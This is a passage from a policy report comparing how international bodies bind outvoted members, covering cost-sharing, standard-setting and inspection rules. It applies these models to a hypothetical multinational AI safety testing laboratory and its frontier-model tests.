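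| CERN | No unanimous ceiling | Two thirds of members voting | Yes |
| EU budget | All member states | Qualified majority in the Council, and the Parliament | Yes |

### Excusing the members that object

A body can let the other members go ahead without making opponents pay. EU leaders did this in December 2025, when they agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. The EU would borrow the money on financial markets, guaranteed by its budget. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia did not want to share the cost, so the leaders agreed that the guarantee would not affect those countries' financial obligations.

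They used enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets nine or more member states adopt EU measures that bind only themselves. The participants normally bear the costs. The three excused countries produce less than 4 per cent of the EU's output, so excusing them raised the other 24 countries' shares by only about 4 per cent. Excusing Germany, which produces about a quarter of the EU's output, would have raised the other countries' shares by about a third.

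The exemption spared the three countries the cost of the loan, but they still had a way to block it because the EU also had to amend its long-term budget rules, which required unanimity. In February 2026 Hungary withheld its consent because Russian oil had stopped reaching it through a pipeline across Ukraine. The governments could not complete the decision until April, after the oil was flowing again. Hungary had been able to gain leverage in another dispute by delaying a loan for which it would pay nothing.

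A drafter who copies the arrangement should therefore identify every decision that an optional project needs, including decisions on guarantees, staff and changes to the financial rules. The participants should be able to make all of these decisions without the members they have excused.

### When excusing helps and when it invites free-riding

A member free-rides when it enjoys the benefits of a project but leaves others to pay for it. Suppose the laboratory's extra $30 million would pay for tests that benefit every member, and that each government values them at $12 million a year. The payers divide the cost equally:

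| Governments that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each excused member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6 million | $6 million | None is excused |
| 4 | $7.5 million | $4.5 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $15 million | Loss of $3 million | None, because the project fails |

Each of the five governments does best if it is excused and at least three others pay. But if three ask to be excused, the other two will not continue, and all five lose a project that would have benefited each of them. In this case the laboratory should make everyone pay, because a government may be objecting only to shift its share onto the others.

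The answer changes if the two opponents really gain nothing from the tests. Making them pay would bring in $12 million a year, but if they left the laboratory in response, it would lose that money and the $20 million they were already paying. In that case, excusing them from the increase would save both the new project and the existing budget.

The other members cannot see how much a government values a project, but they can make an exemption less attractive to a government that values it by reserving some benefits for those that pay. This is easy to do with computing time, as EuroHPC does. The benefits of safety testing are harder to restrict. If the laboratory finds that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it should warn every government, including those excused from paying. The laboratory could still let only paying members fill staff posts, receive training and choose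 which models to test first.

The governance body should also keep its basic tests, security and permanent staff in a compulsory budget, and allow exemptions only for additional projects. Each project could start only when members had pledged its full cost, which would show early whether too many were hoping others would pay. A member that joined a project later would owe part of its development costs, so members could not avoid paying by waiting.

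CERN's experience suggests that a member excused from a project may join it later. In 1968 Britain declined to join a planned accelerator because of the cost, and the supporters continued planning without Britain. CERN's designers then found a cheaper way to build the machine next to the existing laboratory, and at the end of 1970, before construction began, Britain agreed to take part.

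## Making outvoted members follow a common standard

A common standard is harder to enforce than a payment, because each government has to write it into its own rules and apply those rules to companies.

Suppose the laboratory's five governments vote four to one for a standard that tells developers how to guard model weights, the files of numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The government that voted no thinks the precautions cost too much. What happens to that government depends on which of several existing designs the founders copied.

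### Comply or report a difference: civil aviation

The weakest design lets an outvoted member depart from a standard as long as it tells the others. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, uses this design for rules on matters such as pilot licences and air traffic control.

Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, two thirds of its Council can adopt a standard. The Council has 36 seats, so 24 governments could set a standard for all 193 members. The other members can stop it only if a majority of the membership, 97 governments, register disapproval, normally within three months.

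Article 38 then allows each member to depart from a standard. A state that finds it "impracticable" to comply, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if ICAO has amended an existing standard. No one has to approve the state's reasons. ICAO passes the notice on to the other members.

Drafting a standard usually takes about two years, according to ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree*. In ICAO's outline of the process, the standard takes effect roughly four months after the Council's vote and applies four months later, and members must report differences at least a month before it applies. Changing the treaty itself takes far longer. In October 2016, governments signed an amendment to enlarge the Council from 36 to 40 seats, and the last of the 128 required ratifications arrived in June 2026, according to ATCNews' *International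 community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026).

A duty to report can harm a member that keeps a lower standard. Other members have to recognise its airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, so its airlines may be shut out of other countries. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules of the air apply without national exceptions.

Under this design, the government that lost the vote on model weights could report that its developers will not take the precautions. The other four could then refuse to share sensitive test results with those developers, but they would still be at risk if someone stole the weights. The design also depends on honest reporting. A government that neither complies nor reports may go unnoticed until an audit or an accident.

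Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) counts ICAO's standard-setting among the functions AI governance needs. It adds that governments were more willing to make formal treaty commitments when they founded ICAO at the end of the Second World War than they are now. Requiring governments only to report where they differ from a standard places little burden on them, so it may be the easiest design to win support for.

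### Tacit acceptance with an opt-out: health rules

The World Health Organization (WHO) treats silence as consent. Under Articles 21 and 22 of its constitution, its assembly can adopt regulations by simple majority on subjects such as the international spread of disease. The regulations bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations by a deadline.

The main rules made under this power are the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report dangerous outbreaks, among other duties. A government now has ten months from the official notice to reject an amendment, which takes effect two months after that deadline.

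A partial opt-out, called a reservation, is harder to obtain than a full rejection. If at least a third of the other states object to a reservation, the assembly can refuse it by majority vote as incompatible with the purpose of the regulations, whereas no one can refuse a rejection. A government that dislikes one paragraph of an amendment may therefore find it simpler to reject the whole amendment.

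In June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The United States joined the consensus, but after a change of government it rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. It objected that their wording was vague and threatened American sovereignty. The amendments took effect for most other countries that September.

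The new United States government used the opt-out to undo what the previous government had agreed to, although the country had not lost a vote. Drafters should expect this whenever the period for objecting is long enough to include an election. A shorter period would reduce the risk but give parliaments less time to examine the change.

Under the opt-out, a standard for securing model weights would bind only the four governments that supported it. That may be tolerable for a standard that helps even if some governments don't follow it, such as a duty to warn other governments about serious incidents. It is a poor design for weight security if the government that opts out hosts the most capable models, because thieves will look for the least protected copy.

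### Tacit acceptance that objectors can defeat: shipping rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL. Most of its detailed rules are in annexes. Under Article 16, an annex usually changes in three steps:

1. Two thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment.
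2. The parties have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
3. Otherwise the amendment enters into force six months later for every party, except those that have declared that they do not accept it or that they must first approve it expressly.

Most amendments pass through these steps without controversy. When the IMO's environment committee changed an appendix on ships' rubbish, for example, governments had until 1 February 2005 to object. None did, and the change took effect that August, according to *Amendments to the Appendix to Annex V*. The IMO resolution requiring ships to report their fuel consumption used the same procedure, with objections due by 1 September 2017.

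This design is weaker on paper than the WHO's, because a government can opt out alone and a large enough group can defeat the amendment for everyone. In practice, it binds more tightly. Bhatt points out in *US renews threat against IMO states backing Net-Zero Framework* that countries that accept a rule enforce it on every ship in their ports, including ships from countries that rejected it. MARPOL requires them to give such ships no more favourable treatment than others. Shipowners whose government has opted out of an amendment therefore still have to comply with it, unless they avoid much of the world's trade.

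Access to markets could do the same for AI. If four of the laboratory's governments barred models whose developers ignored the security standard, a developer in the fifth country would have to follow it or lose those customers. But compliance would be harder to check than it is for ships, which inspectors can board in port, because the computers that hold a model's weights may never leave the country that opted out. Market access is better suited to standards that a regulator can check by testing the model, such as a requirement that it refuse certain requests.

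The tonnage test also gives some small countries great influence. Shipowners register their vessels where it suits them, and Liberia's and Panama's fleets together make up roughly a third of the world's tonnage. If both countries objected, a few more flag states could bring the objectors' share to half. An AI body that counted objections by computing capacity would have a similar problem if companies built their data centres wherever rules were lightest.

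### The Net-Zero Framework: a majority that did not vote

The IMO's recent attempt to price greenhouse gas emissions shows what can happen under this procedure when a measure has a powerful opponent. The Net-Zero Framework would set limits on the emissions intensity of ships' fuel, tightening between 2028 and 2035. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund whose purposes include helping developing countries.

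In April 2025 the committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to Bureau Veritas' *Marine Environment Protection Committee 83rd Session (MEPC 83) Summary Report*. Approval sent the draft to a second vote, on adoption, in October. IMO expected the rules to enter into force by tacit acceptance 16 months after adoption, the minimum of ten months plus six, according to its *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025). The April majority was 80 per cent of the votes cast, above the two thirds needed for adoption.

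The United States then put pressure on the other voters. In August, four American cabinet secretaries declared that the United States would accept no environmental agreement that unduly burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). On 10 October, days before the session, it threatened to act against governments that voted in favour. According to Supply Chain Dive, the measures under consideration included visa restrictions and barring those countries' ships from American ports. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) also reported threats of tariffs and port taxes.

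At the session, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed replacing tacit with explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. MARPOL lets the committee choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. Two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, must then accept the amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the parties that accept it.

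The change matters because many governments are slow to reply. Suppose 40 of 108 parties never respond. Under tacit acceptance, their silence counts as acceptance, and it takes objections from 36 governments to block the amendment on numbers alone. Under explicit acceptance, 72 governments must accept it, but only 68 are left to do so. Bureau Veritas describes this dispute over procedure as the point on which the divisions crystallised.

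On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, both large shipowning countries, abstained even though most of the EU voted to continue.

If the same governments had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have won 46 per cent of the votes, short of the 67 per cent it needed. This comparison is rough, because some governments that voted to wait might have voted for the framework. But The Maritime Executive reported that supporters feared losing, or winning too narrowly for the result to carry authority, and may have been relieved by the delay.

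The extra year did not produce a deal. The framework survived talks in September 2026 largely intact, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026). By late November, however, several delegations were arguing that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not cover compulsory payments, as reported in *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (Ship & Bunker, 2026). Opponents now had a legal objection as well as a political one, because MARPOL requires an amendment to relate to the substance of the annex it changes.

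The committee met from 30 November to 4 December 2026. On the first day it took over the Friday that the IMO had set aside for the adoption vote, and the vote never happened. In *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Gao (2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained this by saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the later work on guidelines and certification.

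Governments instead agreed on an outline for a new text. It would replace the framework's two levels of emissions targets with one, at least at first, and let companies comply by investing in emissions-cutting projects, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. Talks on the text resume in April 2027. The rules could enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

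The United States was never outvoted on adoption, because the supporters did not put the question to a vote. Having a legal right to opt out did not satisfy the United States, probably because opting out would not have protected American ships in foreign ports. This is a problem for anyone who relies on market access to bind an outvoted member, because the more a rule affects countries that reject it, the more reason a powerful opponent has to stop it from passing.

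American pressure may not fully explain the result. An emissions charge is closer to a tax than most technical standards are, and oil producers and some flag states had their own reasons to oppose it. In December, an observer from a German conservation group counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. The committee can still act on less contentious matters. At its spring 2026 session, it adopted the world's largest emission control area, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Adopts World’s Largest Emission Control Area and Other Issues at MPEC*.

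Avoiding a vote did not satisfy everyone either. Tuvalu, which wants a stronger rule, said it might take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. The EU and Britain already have similar rules, so shipping companies that hoped for one global standard may face several.

The laboratory's founders could at least make postponement harder with a clause such as this:

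> Postponing a vote on a standard requires the same majority as adopting the standard. The Council may postpone each vote once, for no more than three months.

The Saudi motion won 54 per cent of the votes, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. The framework might then have lost the vote on adoption the same afternoon, but its supporters would have known a year earlier whether it had enough support. A secret ballot would do more to protect governments from threats, but parliaments could no longer see how their own ministers had voted.

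### Binding adjustments: the Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) binds outvoted parties to some majority decisions, with no opt-out. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the limits on substances that the treaty already controls. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision is "binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

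The double majority replaced an earlier test. The two thirds originally had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances, according to amendment text published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. That test favoured industrial countries, which used most of these substances. The double majority protects both industrial and developing countries. Developing countries make up roughly three quarters of the parties, so without it they could outvote all the industrial countries. Under a test based on consumption, the industrial countries could ignore most of the membership.

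An AI treaty could divide its members into those that host frontier developers and those that do not. With 12 hosts and 48 others, a new limit would need 40 votes if every member voted, including at least seven from hosts and 25 from the others. A limit backed by six hosts and all 48 others would fail despite having 90 per cent support.

Some adjustments are small. Each country's limit on HCFCs, which had replaced more harmful refrigerants called CFCs, included a percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. In 1995 the parties lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). A country that had consumed 100,000 tons of CFCs in 1989 therefore lost 300 tons of its HCFC allowance.

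Other adjustments change a great deal. At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties moved the deadline for ending CFC consumption in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes the Copenhagen adjustments as binding on all parties.

### Why new substances need ratification

The same meeting also brought HCFCs and methyl bromide under control, but by amendment, as Article 2(10) requires for any new substance. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. A government that ratified a limit on CFCs knew which industries it was exposing to tighter limits, but it could not have known which substances a majority might add later, and a new one could affect farmers instead of refrigerator makers.

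The parties to the Montreal Protocol used the same process in 2016 for HFCs, which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. The text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) adds HFCs as a new group with their own limits. The United States ratified the amendment only in 2022. Once a country has ratified it, later votes can tighten that country's HFC limits as they can for any other controlled substance, so each new danger requires its consent only once.

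For AI, the equivalent of a listed substance is a danger that the core of the treaty names and the annex may therefore cover:

| | Ozone treaty | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A majority can | Reduce the permitted amount of a listed substance | Lower the permitted score on tests for a listed danger, such as help with cyberattacks |
| A majority can | Bring forward the date of a ban | Bring forward the date by which developers must comply |
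| A majority can | Revise the figure for how much damage a listed substance does | Revise how much weight each test result carries |
| Only ratification can | Add a substance | Add a danger, such as large-scale manipulation of voters |

The line is harder to draw for AI. A chemical either is or is not methyl bromide, but a model that can take over laboratory equipment might fall under cyberattacks, biological weapons or both. Each entry on the list needs a definition a panel could apply, preferably with examples of what it excludes. The third row also needs a limit, since a majority could turn a minor test into a ban by giving that test enough weight.

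The treaty's timetable would be too slow for some AI standards. Proposals must reach the parties six months before the meeting that considers them, so even an adjustment that everyone supports takes about a year from proposal to effect. Adjustments must also be based on a scientific assessment. The laboratory could shorten the notice to one month for replacing a test that no longer works and keep it at six months for changes to the permitted score.

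Article 2(9) is the strongest voting rule among these treaties, but the parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so no government has had to carry out one it voted against. The possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, but affordable substitutes for CFCs probably helped more. Governments that object to an AI standard may have no comparable alternative.

### CEN and CENELEC: adopt the standard and withdraw your own

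Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN for most industries and CENELEC for electrical products, routinely bind outvoted members. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including all EU countries, Britain and Turkey.

A European standard passes if at least 55 per cent of the members voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. The Council of the EU uses the same percentages but counts abstentions as votes against, whereas the vote on a standard ignores them. If ten of the 34 members abstained, 14 votes in favour would meet the 55 per cent requirement, compared with 19 under the Council's rule.

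Every member, including those that voted no, must then publish the standard as its own national standard, usually within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. While a European standard is being drafted, members must also stop work on competing national standards. The main exception is for national laws that a standards body has no power to change, which it can have noted in the text as deviations.

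These rules leave an outvoted standards body with very little freedom, but European standards, like those of ISO and IEC, do not by themselves bind companies. The EU gives companies an incentive to follow them. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that takes another route has to show that it meets those requirements. The standards that protect the American electricity grid, by contrast, become compulsory once a federal regulator approves them.

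For the AI Act, this system has been slow. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity by April 2025, but their joint AI committee missed the deadline. The first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month, the two bodies agreed that the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the public comment stage, and aimed to have them available by the last quarter of 2026.

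Skipping the final vote saves months, but it takes away an outvoted member's second chance to persuade the others. The standards also have to satisfy the Commission, because companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the Commission cites them.

### Common specifications: when the standards are late or inadequate

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models if the standards bodies fail. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced something that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the official journal or expected there within a reasonable time.

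Common specifications are implementing acts, so the committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft by the Council's double majority. There are three possible results:

- If a double majority is in favour, the Commission adopts the specifications.
- If a double majority is against, it cannot adopt them, though it can amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee.
- If neither side reaches a double majority, the Commission may usually adopt them anyway. It may not do so if at least 14 states oppose them, or if they concern the protection of human health or safety.

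Suppose 12 states vote in favour, ten vote against and five abstain. Specifications on record-keeping could probably go ahead with the support of fewer than half the governments, but specifications for AI in medical devices probably could not, because they concern health. A government that wants to stop the Commission therefore needs to know which category a draft falls into before it looks for allies.

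Common specifications have almost the same effect as a cited standard. A company that follows them is presumed to comply, and a company that doesn't must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. A government that thinks the specifications are inadequate can ask the Commission to change them but cannot substitute its own. When a suitable standard appears in the official journal, the Commission must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

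This fallback also puts pressure on the standards bodies, because a minority that delays a standard may end up with one written by officials. The laboratory could use the same fallback. If the members' experts had not agreed on a test by a set date, the secretariat could draft one, and the Council could adopt it by majority vote for use until the experts finished theirs. But the secretariat may know less about frontier models than the companies whose experts failed to agree.

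### Choosing a design for each kind of standard

A founding agreement can use several of these designs, as long as it states which one applies to each subject. A binding adjustment works best for the standard on model weights, because one poorly guarded copy can defeat everyone else's precautions. If the government likely to be outvoted would refuse to join on those terms, the founders could instead use tacit acceptance and restrict market access for developers that do not comply.

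| Design | What an outvoted member can do | Time from vote to effect | AI standards it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply or report (aviation) | Keep its own rule and report the difference | About eight months | Test reports, documentation and shared terms | Members neither comply nor report |
| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out (health) | Reject the change by a deadline | At least 12 months | Incident warnings, which help even if some members stay out | The member that matters most opts out |
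| Tacit acceptance that objectors can defeat (shipping) | Opt out, or gather enough objectors to defeat the change | At least 16 months | Requirements that importing countries can check on the model itself | Opponents prevent the vote, or the rule arrives too late |
| Binding adjustment (ozone) | Comply or leave the treaty | About six months after official notice | Thresholds and deadlines for dangers already on the list | A new danger is not on the list, or members avoid using the vote |
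| European standard (CEN and CENELEC) | Adopt the standard and withdraw its own; companies may choose another method | Usually up to six months after publication | Detailed engineering and management methods that support a law | Experts take years to agree |
| Common specifications (EU AI Act) | Ask the Commission for changes; companies may prove an equivalent solution | Set in each measure | Temporary rules where standards are late or inadequate | Officials lack expertise, or too many governments object |

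## Making outvoted members accept testing and inspection

Testing requires more of an outvoted member than paying a bill or changing a rule, because testers need a company in that member's territory to provide the model, its documentation and access to engineers. If the laboratory's Council voted four to one to test a new frontier model for cyberattack skills, and the developer were based in the country that voted no, that country's government could keep the testers out.

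That government could also let the testers in and still spoil the test, because results depend heavily on how testers set it up. In 2025 several governments' AI institutes ran a joint exercise on agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in the cybersecurity part, two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the exercise may have underestimated what the models could do. These faults occurred even though the institutes wanted accurate results. A developer that wanted a low score could supply faulty tools on purpose, or cut off each attempt before the model had finished.

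### When no majority forms

An agreement that provides for inspections has to specify whether members need votes to start an inspection or to block one. Two arms control treaties take opposite approaches.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The head of the treaty's organisation checks that the request is in order and gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members vote against it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, according to the American think tank FDD (2024), so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

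The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) instead allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it. The Council must decide within 96 hours of a request. If it approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. Otherwise, preparations for the inspection stop. Nobody has used this procedure, because the treaty has not entered into force.

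Neither treaty lets the requesting state or the inspected state vote. In a 51-member council that includes both, 49 members could therefore vote. The chemical weapons rule would require 39 votes to stop an inspection, and the test ban rule would require 30 to start one:

| For the inspection | Against | Abstaining | Chemical weapons rule | Test ban rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 4 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
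| 25 | 20 | 4 | Goes ahead | Does not start |
| 12 | 35 | 2 | Goes ahead | Does not start |
| 5 | 42 | 2 | Stopped | Does not start |

In the second row, more members support the inspection than oppose it, but the test ban rule prevents it. In the third row, opponents outnumber supporters by almost three to one, but the chemical weapons rule lets the inspection proceed. An abstention makes an inspection more likely under the chemical weapons rule and less likely under the test ban rule. This matters because governments often abstain to avoid offending a powerful state.

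Once inspectors start work under the test ban treaty, the default changes to letting them continue. They send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection goes on unless 26 of the 51 members vote to end it within the next 72 hours. Drilling needs a separate vote, with 26 members in favour. An AI agreement could similarly set different defaults for different steps. Testers might be allowed to start querying a model unless the agreement's council stopped them, but need majority approval to examine its weights.

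The laboratory cannot simply copy either fraction. With five members, and two of them barred from voting, only three votes remain. Three quarters of five, rounded up, is four, so nobody could ever stop a request, however abusive. The test ban's proportion comes to three votes out of five, which would give each of the three remaining members a veto. A clause for a small body should use a number its voters can reach:

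> Any member, or the director, may request a test of a frontier model that a member controls. The test begins within seven days unless three members find the request abusive or outside this agreement. Neither the requesting member nor the member that controls the model may vote.

Even a strong right to demand inspections does little if nobody uses it. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. After the United States and its allies launched missiles at Syria in 2018, Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why the United States had not first demanded an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons sites to strike them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up his question.

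One possible reason is that a state that requests an inspection must provide the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its intelligence sources. An inspection that finds nothing would also embarrass the accuser. For AI, the laboratory could avoid most of these accusations by testing every model that crosses the capability threshold and using challenge tests only for suspected concealment.

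### The votes on Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements that states make to show they are not diverting material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors can find by majority vote that a state has broken its agreement. Since 2024 it has voted against Iran at least six times:

| Date | What the board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
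| June 2024 | Called on Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| November 2024 | Censured Iran again for failing to cooperate | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in breach of its obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Urged full cooperation and information on uranium stocks | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demanded information and access to nuclear sites | 21 | 3 | 10 |
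| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The IAEA board's June 2024 resolution censuring Iran was not binding, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). After the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, Iran reportedly announced it would open a new enrichment plant and produce more enriched uranium, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025).

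Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that inspectors had been due to visit a newly declared enrichment facility the day the bombing began. Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes and later let inspectors return only to undamaged sites. In September 2025 it agreed with the agency on a process for resuming inspections at the damaged sites. It formally ended that agreement after the November vote, but it had already called it void and had taken no steps to carry it out.

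War broke out again in February 2026. The board demanded access in June, but access was not restored, according to WTOP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026) and later reports. The board's referral of Iran to the Security Council in September could in theory lead to sanctions, but Russia and China, which voted against the referral, can veto them, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports. One member could not vote on either decision because it had not paid its contributions.

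The International Atomic Energy Agency's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency cannot account for roughly 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade before the 2025 strikes. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

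Iran argues that blaming it for the interruption confuses cause and effect, because others attacked the sites, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and its conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

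The bombing is a more likely cause of the lost access than the vote the day before it, but three further majority votes have failed to restore access. The board was not voting on whether to send inspectors, because Iran already owed the agency access. If the board had been, the test ban treaty's proportion would have required 21 of the 35 votes, which the majorities of 2026 reached but those of 2024 and 2025 did not. Under the chemical weapons rule, opponents would have needed 27 votes to stop the inspections, and they never had more than three. That rule would have authorized the inspections every time, but Iran could still have kept the inspectors out.

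A drafter can at least prevent delay by the body itself. Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board put off the report three times and took 15 months, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The laboratory's agreement should require the director to report a refused test to every member, without a vote, within a fixed period such as ten days.

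Iran's ambassador said after the referral that his country would cooperate only as far as "circumstances and safety permit", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). A government that hosts an AI developer could raise a similar safety concern. The laboratory's inspectors should therefore leave out of their reports where a company keeps its model weights and how it guards them, because those details would help thieves or attackers.

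### Access, secrets and costs

The chemical weapons rules balance access against secrecy in a way that an AI agreement could copy. An inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and must give inspectors access to the requested site so that they can establish the relevant facts. It may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the treaty. If it offers less than full access, it must try to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. In their final report, which goes to every member, the inspectors assess how much access and cooperation they received.

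For AI, a general duty to give access would leave too much room for a reluctant developer. The annex could be more specific:

| Testers need | A reluctant developer could | The annex could require |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | Supply an older or more cautious version | A digital fingerprint of the model's files, to compare with the version in use |
| Working tools and enough computing time | Supply faulty tools or set short limits | A trial run on sample tasks, and settings chosen by the testers |
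| Records of training and earlier tests | Send them late or with long passages blacked out | A list of documents and a deadline |
| Engineers who know the model | Keep them unavailable | Named staff who must answer questions during the test |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. Comparing fingerprints can show that the tested model matches the one the company is selling. But it cannot reveal a second model that the company has hidden, so the laboratory would still need challenge tests.

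To protect the weights, testers can work on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. The laboratory could also let a government object to individual inspectors, but not to the whole team. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state refuse an observer from the state that requested the inspection, but the final report records the refusal.

These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but don't eliminate it. In their draft treaty on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of verification that it could expose sensitive information.

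Special chips might eventually let a developer prove what it has done while revealing less to inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an added processor that produces verifiable claims about how the chip has been or will be used. If two rival blocs distrusted each other's designs, each could supply one of two such processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security designs would often not be secure enough for this.

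One proposal is for overseers to pick about one in every 1,000 finished chips at random and test it extensively. This would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one tampered chip if someone had tampered with 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if someone had tampered with one. A single chip may be enough to steal a powerful model, so the sampling is better at detecting a large secret training programme than at preventing theft.

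The laboratory's compulsory budget should pay for the testers, so that an outvoted member cannot stop a test by refusing to fund it and a poorer member can afford to request one. The developer would provide its own staff and computing time, up to a limit set in the annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention discourages abusive requests by having its Council consider whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost. The laboratory could do the same and include the developer's expenses in that cost.

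### Joint tests and recognition of results

Governments have so far tested models together only voluntarily. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members (UK AISI, 2026) and had run three joint exercises by the end of 2025. One, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

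The third exercise, on agents, was the network's largest. Nine of the ten members took part; the United States is not on the list of participants. One group tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Another tested agents' cybersecurity skills. The institutes mainly wanted to improve test methods rather than judge the models. They used public tests and did not name the models, and the cybersecurity group used models whose weights were already public.

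The exercises are useful preparation for compulsory testing, but they do not show that it would work. No government had to give outsiders access to a developer it wanted to protect, and no model could be taken off the market for failing.

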